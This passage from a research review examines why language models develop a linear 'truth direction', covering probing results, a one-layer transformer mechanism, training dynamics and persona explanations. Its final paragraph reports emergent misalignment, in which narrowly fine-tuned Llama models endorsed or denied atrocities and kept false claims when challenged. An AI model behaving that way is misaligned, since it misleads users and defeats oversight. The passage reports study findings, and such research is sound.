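Better training could also produce the trend without any change in size. Llama-2-7B passed none of Bao and colleagues' topics, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is almost the same size and has the same number of dimensions, passed four. Mistral-7B also passed four, as many as Llama-2-13B, and scored higher than a 13-billion-parameter Llama model in Liu and colleagues' tests. The gain from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B also supports this explanation, although it concerns lies.

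"Better training" could mean more or better text during pretraining, or better instruction training afterwards. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that probes trained on the base version of Mistral-7B were 96% accurate on city statements in the instruction-trained version, the same as probes trained on that version. On Spanish translations, the base model's probes were 89% accurate and the instruction-trained model's were 84% accurate. Instruction training therefore changed the direction very little. But these statements were affirmative, and Laubrock found that fine-tuning greatly improved transfer to negated statements in two other models.

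An improvement that comes from better training could reflect either more knowledge or a more abstract representation. To separate the four explanations, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on the same text, with copies saved at different stages of training. They could then make four comparisons.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge | Use only statements that every model judges correctly, with and without "not" | The larger models' advantage disappears |
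| More abstract representation | Use the same statements, and compare models whose probes are equally accurate on the training dataset | Probes still transfer better in the larger models |
| More dimensions | Project all activations at random onto the same number of dimensions and retrain the probes | The advantage shrinks |
| Better training | Compare models of equal size after different amounts or kinds of training | Transfer improves without any increase in size |

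Each comparison would have to cover all layers, because truth could outweigh association at a given layer in one model but only at a later layer in another.

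## Why training on text would produce a truth direction

During pretraining, a language model learns only to predict the next token in a large body of text, which has no truth labels. Yet the truth direction comes from training, because probes stayed near chance when Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Tracking truth must therefore help a model predict text or be a by-product of something that does. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues propose a way it could help and build a small model in which it does.

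### True claims beside true claims

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

Suppose every text makes two claims about birthplaces, and there are 100 possible places. In 80% of texts both claims are right, and in the other 20% both places are random. The first claim is about Marie Curie (born in Warsaw) and the second about Albert Einstein (born in Ulm). The table gives the best possible probabilities for the second claim.

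| First claim | Second claim | Probability, ignoring the first claim | Probability, using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie, Warsaw (true) | Einstein, Ulm (true) | 0.802 | 0.998 |
| Curie, Lima (false) | Einstein, Ulm (true) | 0.802 | 0.010 |
| Curie, Lima (false) | Einstein, Oslo (false) | 0.002 | 0.010 |

After a false first claim, the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over all 100 places. On average, using the first claim saves about 0.7 bits when predicting the second place, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. With very many possible answers, the saving approaches

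−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of true texts. This is 1 bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clustering in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of articles in which annotators marked whether each event was certain to have happened or certain not to have. About 2.1% of the events were marked as certain not to have happened. If these events were spread at random, both events would be of this kind in 0.044% of pairs. Among pairs from the same article, the share was 0.090%, about twice as high.

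This is weak support for the hypothesis, because these labels record whether a text presents an event as real. An article that correctly reports that nobody resigned mentions an event that didn't happen but says nothing false. The count therefore shows that denied events cluster, but false statements may not.

### How one layer can separate true from false

The small model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network. Its input is a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "Curie, Warsaw, Einstein, Ulm". In the version that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse mathematically, the attention head averages over the tokens so far. Training changes only the value matrix, which determines what each token contributes to that average.

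Each token has an input vector, which represents it when the model reads it, and an output vector, which raises its probability as the next token. After training, the contributions follow a pattern:

| Token | Adds | Subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Curie | Output vector of Warsaw | Input vector of Curie |
| Warsaw | Input vector of Curie | Output vector of Warsaw |

The first entry is the memorized fact. If all the contributions are equally strong, they cancel in "Curie, Warsaw". Nothing cancels in "Curie, Ulm", because Ulm adds the input vector of Einstein and subtracts its own output vector. The leftover terms make the activation vector longer when the statement is false.

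A linear probe can't detect this difference in length directly. Each token contributes separately, so the activations for "Curie, Warsaw" and "Einstein, Ulm" add up to the same vector as those for "Curie, Ulm" and "Einstein, Warsaw". A linear probe therefore gives the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones, so it can't put both true statements above a cut-off and both false ones below it.

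Layer normalization, a standard step that rescales every activation to the same length, makes true and false statements linearly separable. Suppose each activation contains, besides the terms above, the attribute's own input vector and a position vector that is the same for every statement. Both have length 1, and all the vectors are at right angles to one another. A true statement then has a squared length of 1 + 1 = 2. A false one has four leftover terms, each of length ½ because the attention head averages over two tokens, so its squared length is 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3. Dividing by the length makes the coordinate along the position vector 1/√2 = 0.71 for true statements and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones, so a probe can separate them perfectly using that coordinate alone.

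Normalization also improves the next prediction. After a true claim, less is left over to normalize, so normalization magnifies the score of the second subject's correct attribute and the model predicts it confidently. After a false claim, the correct attributes of the two subjects tie for the highest score, and the probabilities are more evenly spread.

### Facts first, separation later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model, including its embeddings (the input vectors) and attention, on 512 subjects, with 99% of the sequences true. Learning had two phases. In the first, the model memorized the facts, and within 1,000 batches it correctly predicted over 99% of the attributes in true sequences. It gave the correct attribute just as high a probability after a false claim, so it wasn't yet using the first claim in its predictions.

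A linear probe began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 training batches, or roughly a million sequences. The change was abrupt, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false claims. This delay makes sense, because a model can detect a mismatch with a fact only once it has stored the fact. Probes performed at chance on the activations just before normalization and succeeded just after it, as the mathematical analysis predicts.

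Separation took longer when falsehoods were rarer, but it still emerged when only 0.1% of sequences were false. With no false sequences, the fully trained model never developed it. A model with trainable attention can learn to ignore the first claim when every text is true. The simpler model still developed separation because its fixed attention always included that claim.

The two phases also appeared in ordinary small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences from CounterFact, in which both sentences were true or both were false. By the end of training, the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly. But each model learned only one relation, such as where people work.

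### Tests in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false sentences about which languages people speak make Llama-3-8B less confident in a later fact. After two false sentences, the correct language was 4.55 times less probable than after two true ones. Adding three times the mass-mean direction at layer 11 tended to raise the correct language's probability, even after false sentences.

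The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts both results, but the results don't show that clustered falsehoods in the training text caused them. A model good at picking up patterns from a prompt could also infer that people and languages no longer match.

The researchers tested the two phases more directly using copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training. They placed facts after either true or false statements and measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much more uncertain its predictions were after false statements, and how accurately a probe distinguished the two contexts.

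| Training step | Facts completed | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues think this resembles the two phases, but the resemblance is loose because all three measures rise together. By step 3,000, the extra uncertainty had reached 42% of its final value, while the share of completed facts had reached only 28%. They suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training. That is plausible, since each fact could go through the phases at a different time, but these averages can't confirm it. They also found no evidence that layer normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually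 over many layers. The small model therefore shows one possible mechanism, but the separation may arise differently in larger models.

Models may not get steadily better at judging truth during training either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave successive checkpoints of the OLMo3 models labelled examples of obviously true and false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell as the models switched between labelling by what is true and by what sounds true. On a related arithmetic test, OLMo3-32B's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and then recovered to 82% over about 40 billion tokens of training. These tests measure answers and not activations, so a truth direction could have persisted while the models stopped relying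 on it.

### Learning truth by modelling speakers

An earlier paper, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), proposes that the people and organizations that produce truthful text share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can learn to represent this group as a "truthful persona", infer from the context whether the current text comes from it, and continue the text accordingly.

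Their first piece of evidence is that, before Alpaca had written any of its answer to a TruthfulQA question, a linear probe could partly predict whether the answer would be truthful. The best probe had an F1 score of about 65%, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. But the probe may have detected a question's difficulty or false assumptions as well as a persona.

Second, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. This raised its share of truthful answers to other questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions share few facts, so the model must have learned something more general. This could be a persona, but it could also be surface habits such as answering "No". On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the share only from 54% to 59%, a difference within the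 margin of error.

The two explanations overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues present theirs as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis, and Joshi and colleagues leave open which features identify a truthful persona. The small model relies on a comparison with stored facts, so the two explanations lead to different predictions if a persona is identified by style alone.

| Case | Comparison with stored facts | Persona recognized by style |
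|---|---|---|
| A known falsehood in encyclopedic style | Registers as false | Registers as true |
| An unfamiliar truth in encyclopedic style | No signal | Registers as true |
| True and false training texts share one style | A truth direction can still form | No truth direction forms |

Marks and Tegmark's results favour the explanation that models compare statements with stored facts, because their true and false statements come from the same templates and so differ little in style. Style could still affect the probes on more varied text, and a model could use both stored facts and style.

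### Many kinds of fact and consistent falsehoods

Ravfogel and colleagues leave open whether one direction would form for birthplaces, languages and capital cities together, because neither the small model nor the CounterFact models had to learn several relations at once. Their argument suggests that one direction should form if texts that are wrong about birthplaces also tend to be wrong about languages, since a shared signal would then improve both predictions. A shared signal has no such advantage if errors on different subjects are unrelated.

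Joshi and colleagues tested a similar case with invented arithmetic. Each operator had a right and a wrong meaning, and each equation began with a label for its speaker. In one dataset, two speakers almost always used the right meaning for every operator and two almost never did. In the other, each speaker was reliable on different operators. The researchers trained small transformers on each dataset, then trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model's next answer would be right. The probes did better on the other half of the operators when the model had been trained on the first dataset. A direction that generalizes across subjects may therefore depend on sources that are reliable across subjects. Sources that are reliable on only some subjects could favour the narrower directions that Ying and colleagues found.

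Real falsehoods also differ from the random errors in the small model, because many people repeat the same myth and a model can memorize it like a fact. In the small model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. If most texts said that Curie was born in Paris, the same mechanism would mark "Warsaw" as false. This fits the philosophical argument in *Are language models rational?* (2024) that training on text alone doesn't make truth the standard of correctness for a model's internal states. The paper adds that later training with human feedback can reward things other than matching the text.

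*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly compared random errors with consistent ones. The training text contained each mathematical problem once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model that only matches frequencies would score 50%.

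| Model size | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 3.08 billion parameters | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The models somewhat preferred the correct solution to random errors but not to a consistent false rule. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication, where they preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of cases. The experiment measured only outputs, so the models might still have represented the two kinds of solution separately, but nothing in the training text would have marked either kind as true.

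### Truth or the reliability of the source

In the small model's training data, the first claim is true exactly when the second one is (apart from random guesses that happen to be correct), so a signal for "this claim is true" is also a signal for "this text is reliable". When attention is trainable, true and false examples separate much more clearly at the second subject than at the first attribute. At the second subject, the model has not yet read the second attribute, so the second claim is incomplete. The direction there can only represent the truth of the first claim as a prediction about the second, which makes it closer to a signal of reliability.

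Probing studies usually read a model's activations at the end of the statement, where a signal for truth would be more useful than one for the source's reliability. Researchers could distinguish the two signals by training a small model on texts in which reliable sources sometimes make errors. A false claim in a reliable text should score low along a truth direction, while its score along a reliability direction should change only slightly.

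Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) show in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models can learn to use markers of reliability. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements that linked invented names to famous people. One random string marked statements that always agreed with the accompanying questions and answers, and another marked statements that never did. In later training, the model learned more from new statements that carried the reliable marker. The effect was small, and in one test the model learned even more from statements with an unfamiliar marker. The effect also concerns what the model learns from a text, not where its activations lie.

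Results from conversations don't fit a single signal for the reliability of the whole text. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the chakra dialogue, their probe's scores reversed on chakras but not on general science. A signal for overall reliability should have changed the scores on both topics. A signal for reliability on a particular topic would fit these results better, and so would their role-play explanation. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

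Training a model to play a character gives evidence against a direction that only tracks what the speaker believes. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in the voice of historical figures. The model then identified as the character in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was. But the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The character did have some effect, since these falsehoods scored higher than ones the character would have rejected. Scores from Ghosh's probes also moved towards "true" under a persona.

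Training that causes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, had a larger effect. In the same Llama model trained this way, falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28 along the truth direction. When challenged, the model maintained its false claims in 56% of cases, compared with 14% for the models fine-tuned on historical figures. Training that changes a model's general character can therefore change a statement's position along a truth direction, even though most role-play barely changes that position.
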